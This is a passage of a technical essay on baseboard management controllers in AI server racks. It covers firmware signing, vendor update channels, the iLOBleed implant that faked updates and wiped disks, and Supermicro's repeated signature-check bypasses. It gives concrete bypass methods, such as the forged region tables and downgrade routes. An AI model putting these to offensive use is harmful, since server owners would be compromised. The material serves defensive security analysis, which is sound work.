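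Operators also use the controllers to turn on the rack. NVIDIA's procedure for a full restart begins with switching off all the power shelves and waiting three to five minutes for their capacitors to discharge. After the shelves come back on, the controllers on the trays need about two minutes to start. The switch trays then load their software, and only then can the operator use the controllers to power on the compute trays. This order ensures that the NVLink connections are working when the GPUs start. Without controllers, technicians would have to do this by hand in every rack.

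While the rack is running, power control can prevent a larger failure. A GB300 rack has eight power shelves that can supply 33 kW each. If four failed, the other four could supply 132 kW, which is enough for the 120 kW that a GB200 rack usually needs but less than the 142 kW that a GB300 rack can need. A GB300 rack drawing more than 132 kW would then have to reduce its load quickly. AMI's rack manager has a "GPU power brake" for such emergencies, as well as ordinary power caps.

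Operators would also find repairs much harder without remote access. The GB300 release notes describe an authentication fault that blocked operators from the controllers and interfered with firmware updates and other functions until NVIDIA fixed it.

Some of these jobs have alternatives. Lenovo's guide recommends using nvidia-smi, an ordinary program on the host, to monitor and manage the GPUs. On NVIDIA's switch trays, operators can leave the controller's network port unconnected and use its functions through the tray's operating system instead. Cutting a controller off from the network is therefore more realistic than removing it. But the controller is then connected to the host, and it still runs whatever firmware its supplier signed.

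### One USB connection instead of many

Today's side links use many kinds of wiring, which makes new servers slow to design and connect. The industry has been moving towards carrying management traffic over USB. Arm added MCTP over USB to its server requirements as an option in October 2024, and in March 2026 DMTF published a draft revision of the *Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) Universal Serial Bus (USB) Transport Binding Specification* (2026).

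The following month, ASPEED announced a demonstration in *ASPEED to Showcase OBMF-ICP over USB Solution for Streamlined Data Center Management* (2026). Its AST2700 controller and a smaller chip, the AST1030, replace several management links with one USB connection to devices such as accelerator modules. The design follows the Open Boot and Management Framework, an OCP project. The demonstration used reference software, so it doesn't show that AI racks already work this way.

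What a controller sends to a GPU would be easier to inspect over one standard USB connection than over half a dozen different links. USB would also be much faster. I2C, a common two-wire side link, usually runs at no more than about 1 Mb/s, while even the old USB 2.0 standard allows 480 Mb/s. If a command to read it existed, copying the roughly 186 GB of memory on one GB200 GPU would take more than two weeks over I2C and about an hour over USB 2.0. The slow side links have so far provided modest protection against large data thefts, and USB would remove most of it.

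Consolidation could also make a controller harder to disconnect. The Open Compute Project's charter for the framework covers start-up messages between a host and its controller, as well as configuration and everyday management. If a host came to need that shared link to boot, its owner could no longer cut the link without also stopping the server.

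## Who decides what code the controller runs?

On most servers, the server maker holds the signing key, and the operator usually decides when to install the firmware the maker has signed. NVIDIA probably signs nearly all the firmware in the compute trays of its current AI racks, even if a tray carries another company's name.

Fixing every security flaw that Moore found would leave this kind of vendor channel in place, because the channel works as the maker designed it and updates arrive through it. A flaw is a mistake that lets someone in against the maker's wishes, and an update can remove it.

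### From source code to a running controller

When a controller powers on, it first runs a small program that the chip designer fixed in the silicon. ASPEED, or the factory that makes its chips, could put hostile code in that program. Hardly anyone would notice, because an outsider would have to extract the program or study the circuits under a microscope. But neither company can change the program once the chip has left the factory.

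ASPEED also gives server makers a software kit with the next stages of start-up code, which are easier to check. These stages now follow U-Boot, a widely used open-source start-up program. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* (Engel, 2019), which presents an IBM engineer's design, partly influenced this approach.

The next layer is the firmware supplier's base, such as AMI's package or OpenBMC. A programmer at the supplier could add code that reaches every server maker using the base. A server maker that has the source code might find the addition by reading it carefully. Operators seldom have the source code of a commercial package.

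The server maker then adapts the base to its own sensors, fans and power circuits. NVIDIA's *Hardware Compatibility List* gives the controller firmware for a GB200 tray built by Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, as "25.06-2_NV_WW_02". The tray's host firmware has the same version number as on NVIDIA's own tray. This suggests that Wiwynn adapted NVIDIA's controller firmware but not its host firmware.

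Next, the maker's computers turn the source code into a finished image. Anyone who controls those computers can add code that isn't in the source files. In 2020 intruders did this to SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, and its customers installed the result because SolarWinds had signed it. Reading the source doesn't reveal the added code, but a second team can detect it by building the same source independently and comparing the two images, provided the build process produces identical files each time.

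Then someone at the maker signs the image. A dishonest employee, a thief with a copy of the key or a government with a legal order could get a hostile image signed, and the signature would look like any other. Development keys, which engineers use to test unfinished firmware, are another risk. In Engel's design they are a publicly known pair, so the maker has to disable them before selling the server. If it forgot, anyone could sign firmware for that machine. Matrosov and Pagani's *Signed and Dangerous* includes leaked keys and leftover debugging features among five ways to get past Secure Boot on the host. Controllers' checks can fail in the same ways.

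A maker could also sign two images with the same version number and send one of them to a single customer. The customer would have to compare its copy with someone else's to find out. NVIDIA (2026) supplies files of reference fingerprints with its GB300 firmware. These files make the comparison easier, but NVIDIA signs them too.

The operator has most control over delivery. On a GB300 tray, an administrator uploads the firmware packages to the main controller over the management network. In NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL Update Examples*, the two packages for one tray take about 11 minutes each, and the new firmware starts running after a full power cycle. Someone who intercepts a package can't alter it without the signing key, but they could withhold it or substitute an older signed version. The operator can keep a copy of each package and search it for suspicious code.

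After HPE encrypted its iLO 5 firmware, Gazet and colleagues took two months to regain the ability to read it, relying on security flaws in the controller. They thought the encryption's benefit to the end user was unclear. Fewer flaws would have made the controller safer from intruders but also harder for independent researchers to inspect.

The installed firmware checks a new image's signature before the controller writes the image to its flash chip, so the old firmware controls whether the new one is accepted. Malicious firmware could block its own replacement, or report an update as installed without installing it. The check can also have flaws when the firmware isn't malicious, and Supermicro has had to fix its check more than once.

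The last check takes place each time the controller starts. In Engel's design, which IBM used in its Power10 servers, it has three stages:

1. The chip's built-in code loads a small first-stage loader and checks it against public keys in write-once memory.
2. That loader uses a second public key to check the full version of U-Boot.
3. U-Boot checks the Linux kernel and the files that Linux needs to start.

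If a signature is wrong, the controller tries a backup image. The signature checks end once Linux is running. Hostile code that enters later, for instance through a flaw in the controller's web server, can stay in memory until the controller restarts, and restarting the host doesn't normally restart the controller.

### What a maker can do alone

A maker with the signing key can at any time produce firmware that the controller will accept. But the maker can't install that firmware in a locked data centre whose management network has no outside connection. It needs a network path, or someone at the operator to install the update.

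Code that was in the controller at delivery is the exception. Firmware could contain an instruction to shut the server down on a certain date without an outside signal. The maker would have to plan this before the sale or hide it in an update that the operator later installs for other reasons.

Operators often have good reasons to install updates. In its release notes for version 1.0.6 of the GB300 firmware, NVIDIA tells operators to upgrade every component in the rack, because otherwise a function that restores faulty NVLink connections may misbehave. The same release returned the host's start-up firmware to an older version. With that version, trays containing Micron or Hynix memory would not boot unless the operator also applied a patch. NVIDIA prominently warned operators about this, but a correctly signed update could still have stopped a whole cluster by accident, and a maker could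 do the same on purpose.

To send an update through the management port, someone has to log in to the controller. NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* requires an account named "admin" on GB200 trays, where the "root" account used by earlier versions is disabled. The operator's own tools log in with the "admin" account, so it isn't evidence of secret access. An account becomes a channel for the maker when the maker can use it too. That could happen if the operator never changed a factory password that the maker knows, or if the firmware contained an account missing from the manual. The maker would still have to reach the controller's network.

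Other firmware is installed through the host. Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware* describes updating a GB300 tray's network cards and drives with ordinary programs on the host's operating system. Isolating the management network does not close this route, because a hostile update tool installed on the host could bring new firmware with it.

Operators cannot use the host instead of the controller to update the most important parts. NVIDIA says its update tool can update the controller, its guard chip and the GPUs on its GB200-generation boards only out-of-band. An operator who disconnects the controllers to keep the maker out therefore also loses the normal way to fix GPU firmware. The operator could briefly reconnect them to an isolated computer for each update, but this is laborious in a cluster with thousands of trays.

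Licences give a maker less control. To use the firmware update tool in NVIDIA's rack manager, an operator has to register a licence that covers NVIDIA Mission Control, the company's software for running AI data centres. If a licence lapses, the operator may lose a convenient tool, but the lapse doesn't put new code on the controller. If the maker checks licences online, it also learns that the system is in use.

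### A permanent link to the maker

An operator who uses a cloud management service agrees in advance to a lasting connection. HPE (2025) describes its service, Compute Ops Management, in a security guide for customers. Once an operator enrolls a server, the server's iLO opens an encrypted connection to HPE's cloud and keeps it open. The service receives the server's inventory and health data, and it can send commands for power control and firmware updates. HPE also advertises that the service provides power-consumption figures and support cases with automatic log uploads.

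The iLO always starts the connection, using the same port as encrypted websites, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections will let it through. After a network fault, the iLO retries at longer and longer intervals until it is trying once a day. The host's operating system is not involved.

The operator can see when an iLO connects and how much data it sends, but can't easily see what the data contains. Each end of the connection checks that the other has a certificate from HPE, which protects customers from impostors. An inspection device placed between them has no such certificate, so the connection fails, and HPE tells customers to configure their inspection to bypass the connection.

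HPE gives its developers no access to customers' data, and a small number of its engineers can read some of it with the customer's approval. The service has passed SOC 2, a common outside audit of security controls. Customers would normally send the power and update commands themselves through HPE's website. But HPE runs the system that relays them, so an intruder in that system, or a government with power over HPE, might be able to send commands that no customer had requested.

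Some updates can arrive without the operator deciding to install them. HPE announced in *iLO firmware requirement for Compute Ops Management* (2022) that the management service would automatically install iLO firmware on enrolled servers with an active subscription. HPE turned this on by default, including for servers already enrolled. The service updates servers in small batches between 8 p.m. and 5 a.m. and can take two or three weeks to reach them all. The iLO restarts but the host keeps running, so the server's users would probably notice nothing.

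An operator can leave the service by turning off cloud management in the iLO, which closes the connection and stops the repeated attempts to connect. HPE says a user has to set up the link again after a disconnection or a factory reset. An operator that doubts the firmware shouldn't rely on a setting inside it and can instead block the connection at its own firewall.

The guide covers iLO 5 and iLO 6, so it doesn't show that NVIDIA's AI racks have a similar link. Dell and Lenovo also offer services that report hardware faults to the maker. For each service, a buyer would have to find out what data leaves the site, whether the service accepts commands, and whether the controller or a separate program makes the connection.

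### Why a root of trust still obeys the key holder

The best-known guidance on protecting firmware is *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published as SP 800-193 by NIST, the US standards agency. It recommends mechanisms that protect a machine against unauthorised changes, detect any that still occur, and recover from attacks quickly. But an update with a valid signature normally counts as authorised, so a system can follow the guidelines in full and still install a hostile update from its maker.

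One common protection uses fuses, tiny connections in a chip that a factory can burn once and nobody can restore. NVIDIA stores a fingerprint *F* of its public key this way in its BlueField network cards. The firmware package contains the full public key *K*, the firmware *m* and a signature *s*. If *H* is the hash function, the chip starts the firmware only if *H(K)* = *F* and *s* is a valid signature on *m* under *K*, and neither condition depends on what *m* does.

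The buyer usually has no say in *F*. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes testers burning the key fingerprints into a chip during its final factory test. Engel's design would let an owner replace the keys for the later stages, but never the first-stage key.

Another form is a separate guard chip for the flash. Typically it holds the controller in reset, checks the firmware in the flash chip and lets the controller start only if the signature is valid. It can also block later writes to protected parts of the flash. In NVIDIA's update examples, the inventory of a GB300 tray includes five guard chips: two for controllers, two for the main processors and one for a programmable logic chip. Some server makers use programmable chips as guards, and *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations* gives a Lattice chip as an example.

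According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a reasonably skilled attacker with access to the board can get around a separate guard's detection by inserting a device between the guard and the flash. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, avoids this by moving the checks inside the chip they protect. Anyone can read its circuit design and firmware and use them in a product. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. They settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). The security firm NCC Group (2023) assessed the design for Microsoft.

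In June 2026 ASPEED (2026) announced that all the management chips it was exhibiting use Caliptra 2.x, including the AST2700 and a new guard chip, the AST1080. ASPEED called the result an "unbreachable" barrier, which is a strong claim for any chip. Caliptra's open design makes it harder to hide a backdoor in the published part. But a buyer still can't easily confirm that the silicon matches the design, and the rest of the controller's firmware may remain secret.

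Caliptra's most interesting feature for a distrustful buyer is that its own firmware needs a signature from the owner as well as the vendor. However, the specification doesn't require chips to have fuses that fix the owner's key. Without them, Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware package at each cold start, so a vendor could substitute a different key and the chip would still start. Caliptra includes the key in its attestation, so an owner who checks the attestation could discover the change afterwards.

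If the fuses contain the owner's key, the vendor can no longer replace Caliptra's firmware without the owner's signature. The owner can block an update but can't run its own version, because the vendor's signature is still required. The ability to block updates is also of limited use to an owner who can't tell a hostile update from a good one.

Attestation doesn't remove the need to trust the maker, because it reports malicious firmware as genuine if the maker signed it. The certificates used for attestation also come from the maker, both in Caliptra and in NVIDIA's own products.

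Debugging functions are another lasting channel. The factory loads secret unlock tokens into chips so that engineers can examine faulty ones, and some debug modes give full access to a chip's internals by design. Caliptra records the debug mode in the device's certificates, so a verifier can see if someone has left a chip unlocked. Using a debug mode usually requires physical access, which the maker gets whenever a customer returns a broken board.

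Older firmware with a valid signature remains a problem too, as it was on iLO 5. The Open Compute Project requires server components to have a way to revoke firmware their makers signed earlier. On the GB300, the update process normally rejects older versions, but an administrator can force the installation with one setting, which operators need when a new release causes trouble. An intruder with the administrator's password could do the same, unless NVIDIA had revoked the older version.

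Caliptra may also give controllers a larger role in starting other chips. In its "streaming boot", a device receives its firmware at start-up from another component, typically a controller. A hostile controller could keep the device from starting by withholding the firmware.

### Whose signatures does one AI tray accept?

NVIDIA's example inventory for a GB300 compute tray has 32 entries for firmware and configuration data, but several entries can come from the same company. For its own DGX version, NVIDIA supplies the host start-up code and the firmware for the controllers, guard chips and GPUs in two signed packages. Lenovo's version is more useful for counting the companies involved, because its update instructions also cover the network cards and drives.

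| Firmware on Lenovo's GB300 tray | How it arrives | Likely signer |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | Through the controller | Lenovo, its firmware supplier or NVIDIA |
| Host start-up firmware | Through the controller | Probably NVIDIA |
| HMC, processors and GPUs | Through the controller | NVIDIA |
| ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 network cards | Through the host | NVIDIA |
| E1.S drives | Through the host | Drive maker |
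| M.2 drives | Through the host | Drive maker, perhaps a different one |

NVIDIA is one signer. The drives add one or two more, assuming that they check signatures, as data-centre drives usually do. In Lenovo's instructions, firmware names for one kind of drive begin with L and those for the other with G, which may point to two suppliers. It is least clear who signs the main controller's firmware. Lenovo or its supplier may use its own key, but the corresponding controller in NVIDIA's inventory has an NVIDIA guard chip, so NVIDIA may have to sign Lenovo's version too. The total is therefore between two and four organisations.

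If the operator uses Secure Boot on the host, that probably adds one or two organisations. Microsoft's certificate covers start-up programs from many companies, and the supplier of the Linux system may have its own key. That makes three to six in all. The rack also depends on the firmware of the power shelves, which are outside the tray. NVIDIA's release notes list versions of this firmware from Delta and LiteOn.

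A short list of signers can cover many programs. Matrosov and Pagani examined 4,000 recent host firmware images from most of the large computer makers. On average, an image accepted about 1,500 signed modules, and some accepted more than 4,000. A flaw in any of them could let an attacker bypass Secure Boot. They also found 30 maintenance programs that hundreds of devices accept, 29 of them under a device maker's own certificate, and showed that such a program can be used to start unsigned code. They studied host firmware in general, so the figures may not apply to an AI tray or to controllers.

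Servers with Intel processors tend to involve more companies. For example, the firmware manual for NVIDIA's DGX B200 has a separate procedure for an Intel network card. Server makers may also repackage NVIDIA's firmware. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article describes how Dell's controller installs firmware for a board of H100 GPUs from a Dell update package.

Buyers of the GB300 tray have fewer companies to vet, but much more depends on NVIDIA. If someone stole NVIDIA's signing keys, or a government forced the company to use them, Lenovo could warn its customers and stop distributing updates signed with those keys. It probably couldn't make the GPUs reject the updates, because the GPUs check for NVIDIA's signature, not Lenovo's.

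## What did the iLOBleed implant do?

iLOBleed was malicious code that intruders hid in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 controllers on servers in Iran. It blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded, and it erased the servers' disks repeatedly. Amnpardaz, a Tehran security company that makes the Padvish antivirus program, announced the discovery on 28 December 2021. The Hacker News' *HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks* (2021) called it the first real-world malware in iLO firmware.

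Nothing published about the case suggests that HPE was involved. The intruders were outsiders, and they probably got in through flaws that HPE had already fixed.

### A module among HPE's own

iLO 4 is the controller in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers. Moore describes an iLO firmware image as a single 24 MB block containing modules that do separate jobs. The firmware has no ordinary file system that an administrator could browse for suspicious files. The intruders modified several of HPE's modules and added one of their own, according to IT World Canada. They disguised the added module as a normal part of the firmware.

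The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021) reported that Amnpardaz had been investigating incidents of this kind since 2020. The company called iLOBleed a rootkit, malware that hides deep in a system and keeps control of it. Because the code was in the controller's flash chip, reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks would not have removed it.

By the time Amnpardaz found the implant, the intruders were using it to wipe disks. They had set it to repeat the wipe at intervals, so a rebuilt server would later lose its data again. An administrator might reasonably blame the new installation, a faulty disk or an intruder still on the network, and rebuild the server a second time.

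Amnpardaz thought the intruders wanted to cover their tracks and didn't expect anyone to find the implant. It called the wiping "a blatant mistake", because destroying data draws attention to malware that was expensive to build and hard to detect. The Record says the implant gave full control of the server but the intruders seem to have used it only for wiping. This is uncertain, because if they had spent months copying data first, the wiping would have erased much of the evidence.

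### Updates that never happened

A controller's installed firmware handles its own updates, and on an infected iLO 4 that firmware included the intruders' code. When an administrator uploaded a new version, the implant simulated the update and left the flash chip unchanged.

SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* quotes Amnpardaz as saying that, to imitate an update, the implant produced the right messages and log entries and displayed the exact number of the new version on the controller's web page and elsewhere. An administrator who read the log would have found a record of a successful update.

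Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces an example from Amnpardaz in which the controller displayed version 2.55, but its login page belonged to version 2.30. HPE had fixed the worst known iLO 4 flaw in version 2.53, so the server's owner would have believed that the flaw was gone.

The version number that a controller displays is just text that its firmware sends. A company that uses these numbers to find servers that need updates would probably have listed the infected ones as up to date. iLOBleed is evidence that this can happen on real servers, which matters to anyone who relies on a controller to identify its own firmware, including an inspector checking an AI cluster.

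A dishonest maker could do the same thing more easily. Attestation could expose firmware that an outsider had altered, but it would report the maker's own firmware as genuine. iLOBleed doesn't show that any maker has done this.

### The wrong login page

The intruders changed the version number on the iLO 4 login page but kept the page's old design. HPE had redesigned the page by version 2.55. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* describes the old page as blue and the new one as black and white. A controller that displayed version 2.55 on a blue login page was therefore suspect.

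Amnpardaz recommended this comparison as the best way to spot an infection, but warned that the intruders might correct the mistake. Critical Insight thought they would do so soon or already had. They only had to copy HPE's new page, which anyone with an up-to-date server could see. The black-and-white page was therefore never proof that a controller was clean, and after December 2021 it was very weak evidence.

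Checking the firmware itself was much harder because HPE did not let customers read it out of the controller. Amnpardaz published fingerprints of clean and infected firmware, but owners had no normal way to calculate the fingerprint of their own copy.

In late January 2022 the company released a free scanner. According to Padvish's *What is iLO?*, the scanner copies the controller's firmware and compares it with a list of known good versions. Critical Insight says the scanner reads the firmware by exploiting known flaws in iLO. It advised against using the scanner, partly because doing so might void the warranty, and suggested asking HPE for help instead.

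So the owner of a suspect server had to exploit old flaws in their own controller to check it for an implant. This method may stop working once HPE fixes those flaws. The scanner also has to get its copy of the firmware from a controller that the intruders may control, so a more sophisticated implant might be able to supply a clean copy. Reading the flash chip directly with separate equipment avoids that problem.

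### Why unplugging the cable wasn't enough

Amnpardaz warned that the implant could infect a server even if the controller's network port was disconnected, because it could also arrive through the host. SecurityWeek reports that this route requires administrator rights on the host's operating system, which intruders often get by ordinary means such as a stolen password.

HPE connected the host to the controller so that administrators could update the controller's firmware from a program on the host, without using the management network. Moore found that iLO 4 automatically logs such a program in with full rights over the controller, without requiring the controller's password. Anyone who takes over the host can therefore take over the controller too.

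Disconnecting the management network cable blocks attacks over that network. But it doesn't stop an infected controller from wiping disks on a schedule, and it makes the controller harder for its owner to monitor. SecurityWeek reports that owners cannot switch iLO off completely.

Several months earlier, in July 2021, Iran's national computer emergency team, Maher, had published a warning about access to iLO, *هشدار در خصوص کنترل دسترسی به سرویس HP-INTEGERATED LIGHTS OUT* (2021). The team had found servers in Iran that were still vulnerable to three known iLO flaws. It wrote that many attacks in the preceding days had come through internal networks, so blocking access from the internet would not be enough. The warning does not mention an implant.

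### Was iLO 5 safe?

Customers heard about iLOBleed from the press before they heard from HPE. On 3 January 2022 one of them asked on HPE's customer forum whether the company had acknowledged the problem. Two days later another customer posted HPE's answer in the same thread, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022). HPE said that the flaw affected iLO 4 but not iLO 5, and that it had released a fix in 2017.

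HPE's formal notice followed on 6 January. In the copy published by BugZero (2022), HPE also lists iLO 2 and iLO 3 as unaffected and tells iLO 4 owners to install the 2017 update. That update fixes CVE-2017-12542, the flaw that let Périgaud and colleagues skip the iLO 4 login.

This advice protected a clean controller, but on an infected one the implant would have faked the update, leaving the owner to believe it had worked. Someone who identified themselves as an Amnpardaz employee made this point in the forum thread on 14 January. They added that even a clean, updated iLO 4 was not safe, because an attacker could reinstall an older version with the flaw, infect it, and then make it display the newer version number.

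The 2017 update left other flaws in place. One, made public in 2018, let an attacker bypass the signature check on updates, according to Black Hat's *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (2021), slides from a conference talk. Maher's warning lists iLO 4 versions before 2.60 and iLO 5 versions before 1.30 as vulnerable, so an owner who had really installed iLO 4 version 2.55 would still have had this flaw.

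Eclypsium, an American firmware-security company, disagreed with HPE about iLO 5. It warned that Gen10 servers, which use iLO 5, could also be affected if they allowed downgrades, despite their hardware root of trust. *DIVD-2021-00039* (Hulshof, 2022), a case file from a Dutch group that warns owners of vulnerable systems, contains a similar warning. HPE's block on downgrades was off by default on Gen10 servers, and older servers didn't have one.

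HPE and Eclypsium can both be right, because they were answering different questions. HPE wrote about one flaw, which iLO 5 never had. Eclypsium asked whether someone could put a similar implant into an iLO 5. Périgaud and colleagues had already bypassed that controller's root of trust, and an attacker who could reinstall the older firmware might be able to bypass it again. Eclypsium's question was more useful to an owner deciding whether to turn on the downgrade block.

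There is little evidence that anyone did this to an iLO 5. According to the forum post, Amnpardaz had seen these attacks affect the firmware of fully updated servers from Gen7 to Gen10, but had found the lasting implant only in iLO 4. The post doesn't explain what the attacks did to the other generations.

HPE now sells servers with iLO 8, but iLO 4 is still in use. In scans in 2026, Moore obtained a crackable form of the administrator's password from 7,816 iLO 4 controllers, more than from iLO 5 and iLO 6 combined. Of these, 669 still had the factory-set password. Anyone with the administrator's password can install firmware, so attackers may still be able to use the route Amnpardaz described on many of these servers.

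### One firm's evidence

Nobody has publicly established who made iLOBleed. Amnpardaz thought the cost of the attack pointed to an advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a skilled, well-funded group, often linked to a state. SecurityWeek mentioned that people suspect the United States and Israel of earlier attacks on Iran, but that is not evidence about this case. By 2018 researchers had published how iLO 4's firmware was structured and how to modify it, so the implant may have cost less to build than Amnpardaz assumed.

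The number of victims is unknown too. Amnpardaz mentioned several incidents at Iranian organisations but didn't name the organisations. The Jerusalem Post's *Weaknesses discovered in Iranian networks after string of cyberattacks* may contain an earlier trace of the implant. In July 2021, after attacks on Iran's transport system, Padvish had detected more than 20 malicious files for Windows, server virtualisation software and firmware. The newspaper doesn't say whether the firmware files came from an iLO.

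Eclypsium found 7,799 iLO controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, about two-thirds of them iLO 4. The login pages of 44 showed obvious signs of ransomware, a different kind of attack whose makers wanted victims to notice it. None of these figures is a count of iLOBleed infections, and they exclude controllers on internal networks.

How the intruders first got in is also unknown. According to The Record, they may have exploited an old iLO flaw over the network, or taken over the host first and moved from there to the controller. Either would fit what Amnpardaz found, and the intruders may have used both.

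Amnpardaz is the only source for almost all of this. Eclypsium and Critical Insight explained the risks, and Eclypsium also measured exposure, but both relied on Amnpardaz for their descriptions of the implant. Critical Insight called the fingerprints "alleged". HPE's notice credits Amnpardaz with the discovery and doesn't mention any examination by HPE.

There are still good reasons to believe the main findings. HPE had an interest in disputing the report if it was wrong, but it responded by naming the flaw and pointing to the fix. Périgaud and colleagues had also already shown that altered firmware could survive in an iLO 4, so the implant didn't require a scientific breakthrough.

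Amnpardaz's record also suggests that it analyses malware competently and reports it accurately. In July 2021 it published an analysis of the malware that had disrupted Iran's railways. Check Point Research's *Indra* (2021) describes how the Israeli company Check Point found many of the same files in public sources, studied them independently and reached matching results. Check Point traced the attack to a group called Indra and doubted that a state was behind it, but the railway malware ran on Windows, so that finding is little evidence of who made iLOBleed.

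There is therefore fairly good evidence that the implant existed and faked updates. The claims about updated servers and other iLO generations are weaker, because they come from a forum post without technical details.

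## Why did Supermicro need three rounds of fixes for its firmware checks?

Supermicro was the world's second-largest server brand by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with 6.1% of the market to Dell's 13.4%, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, a release from the market-research firm IDC (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). These figures cover all kinds of servers, but those with GPUs brought in more than half of the market's revenue. Supermicro's share was just over 9% in the last quarter of 2025, when its revenue from servers with GPUs and other accelerators more than doubled, according to *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record of 444 billion* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026).

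Between January 2025 and January 2026, Supermicro released three rounds of fixes for the check that should keep unauthorised firmware out of its controllers. The first two blocked particular ways of bypassing the check but left the underlying flaw in place. The controller verified a signature over only those parts of an uploaded file that the file itself listed, so an attacker could supply a list that left out the malicious code.

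### How the controller checked an update

Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reconstructed the procedure from the firmware of several Supermicro boards. Ivanov works for Binarly, a firmware-security company. An administrator uploads a firmware image, a single file containing everything the controller will run. The controller then takes three steps:

1. It reads Supermicro's public key from the firmware it is already running, and the signature from the uploaded image.
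2. It reads a table in the image that lists the image's regions, such as the bootloader (the program that starts the rest), the Linux kernel and the main file system. It joins the regions that count as signed and computes one hash over them.
3. It uses the public key to check the signature against the hash. If they match, it writes the image to its flash chip.

If the signed regions are *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₖ, the hash is *d* = *H*(*r*₁ ‖ *r*₂ ‖ … ‖ *r*ₖ), where ‖ means joining regions end to end. The hash doesn't depend on where the regions are in the image, but the controller later runs whatever code it finds at certain positions.

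An attacker could move some of Supermicro's genuine code to an unused part of the image, change the table to point there, and put other code in its original place. The hash would still cover exactly the bytes Supermicro had signed. The attacker didn't have to steal a key or break the cryptography, which was strong (usually RSA-4096 signatures and SHA-512 hashes).

Supermicro could have avoided the problem by signing the whole file as one piece. It probably used a table because some regions hold settings that the signature can't cover.

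Supermicro had two versions of this check. Ivanov studied one on the X12STW-F board (the "X12 check") and the other on the newer X13SEM-F (the "X13 check"). In the X12 check, the controller searched the image for the table, and the table also specified which regions counted as signed. In the X13 check, the table had a fixed position and every region in it counted as signed.

### Each fix and the way around it

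| Supermicro's bulletin | Flaw | Found by | What it got past |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | Alexander Tereshkin, NVIDIA | The original check |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | Binarly | The X12 check after its first fix |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | Binarly | The X13 check, which had no such fix |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | Binarly | The X12 check after its second fix |
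| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | Binarly | The X13 check after its first fix |

Tereshkin, who had also worked on NVIDIA's study of AMI's firmware, found the design error and two programming errors in the checking code. In its first bulletin, Supermicro acknowledged a weakness in the "authentication design".

For the X12 check, Supermicro responded by limiting what the table could contain. Regions could start only at approved positions, and only certain regions could count as signed. Supermicro assumed that a table within those limits would describe the image accurately. But the controller still searched for the table and used the first one it found, so Binarly placed a second table ahead of Supermicro's. The new table's single entry had an approved name and position and covered all the genuine code, which Binarly had gathered in one place. Binarly could then replace the bootloader, and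 Binarly's code ran every time the controller started.

Ivanov next looked at the X13SEM-F and found that its check had no such limits. Supermicro's January bulletin had listed this board as fixed from firmware version 01.03.38, yet version 01.03.47 still had the design error. The bulletin covered three flaws together, so the earlier update may have fixed only the two programming errors on this board.

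In the second round, Supermicro changed both checks to require that the table be in its proper place and list a region that included that place. The company seems to have assumed that if a table listed its own location, the hash would cover the table and nobody could alter it. In the X12 check, however, an attacker could mark that region as unsigned, and the hash would skip it. In the X13 check, the region had to count as signed but could be tiny, so the hash covered only a small part of the altered table. When Supermicro added the new requirements to the X12 check, it also removed the first round's limits, which gave an attacker more freedom.

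Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, thinks the new X12 requirements were an attempt to block the method Binarly had demonstrated earlier. Supermicro had asked Binarly for a sample image as proof that the attack worked. Such a sample helps confirm a flaw, but it may also have encouraged the developers to block only that image.

Binarly reported the X13 bypass on 16 October 2025, according to its *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. Supermicro confirmed it eight days later and published its third bulletin on 17 January 2026.

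The third fix for the X12 check addresses the cause by requiring that the table the controller reads is the same one that goes into the hash, and that the whole table is hashed and marked as signed. In the X13 check, regions can now start at only two positions, which in practice forces the hash to cover the table and all the important code. Ivanov reviewed both changes and concluded that they stop this whole class of attack.

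Supermicro's third bulletin lists more than 120 affected boards and chassis modules. One of them, the H13DSG-OM, is a board for AMD's MI300X AI accelerator, according to Supermicro's *Security Center*. Some boards need a transitional firmware version before they can take the fix, so an operator may have to update those servers twice.

### What the fixes left open

The root of trust on the X13SEM-F didn't stop altered firmware from running. Binarly's test image contained a modified Linux kernel, and the controller started it whether or not the root-of-trust feature was on. Ivanov found that the controller checked only the bootloader at start-up. In Engel's design for ASPEED's AST2600, the bootloader then checks the kernel, and Binarly had found code for this step in the firmware of another Supermicro board. On the X13SEM-F, the kernel's only protection was the check on updates. The January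 2026 fixes that Ivanov reviewed all concern that check, so the controller may still not check the kernel at start-up.

Supermicro also kept the same public key in the latest firmware for both boards, so the older, flawed versions still have valid signatures. The new checks reject those versions because their images have regions in places that are no longer allowed. But if someone finds a way around that restriction, those versions will pass the checks again. Ivanov recommends new keys, which would give more lasting protection.

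Before the last fix, Binarly could reinstall older firmware on the X13SEM-F, although Supermicro lists rollback protection among the features of its recent servers. Supermicro notes that some features may not apply to every product.

The third weakness is that Supermicro put the new X13 restrictions in an ordinary software library on the controller's Linux system, while the original check ran in OP-TEE, an environment isolated from Linux. Ivanov saw no clear reason for this choice. An intruder with full rights on a running controller might be able to bypass the restrictions and then install code that survives a restart.

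### A key named "DO NOT TRUST"

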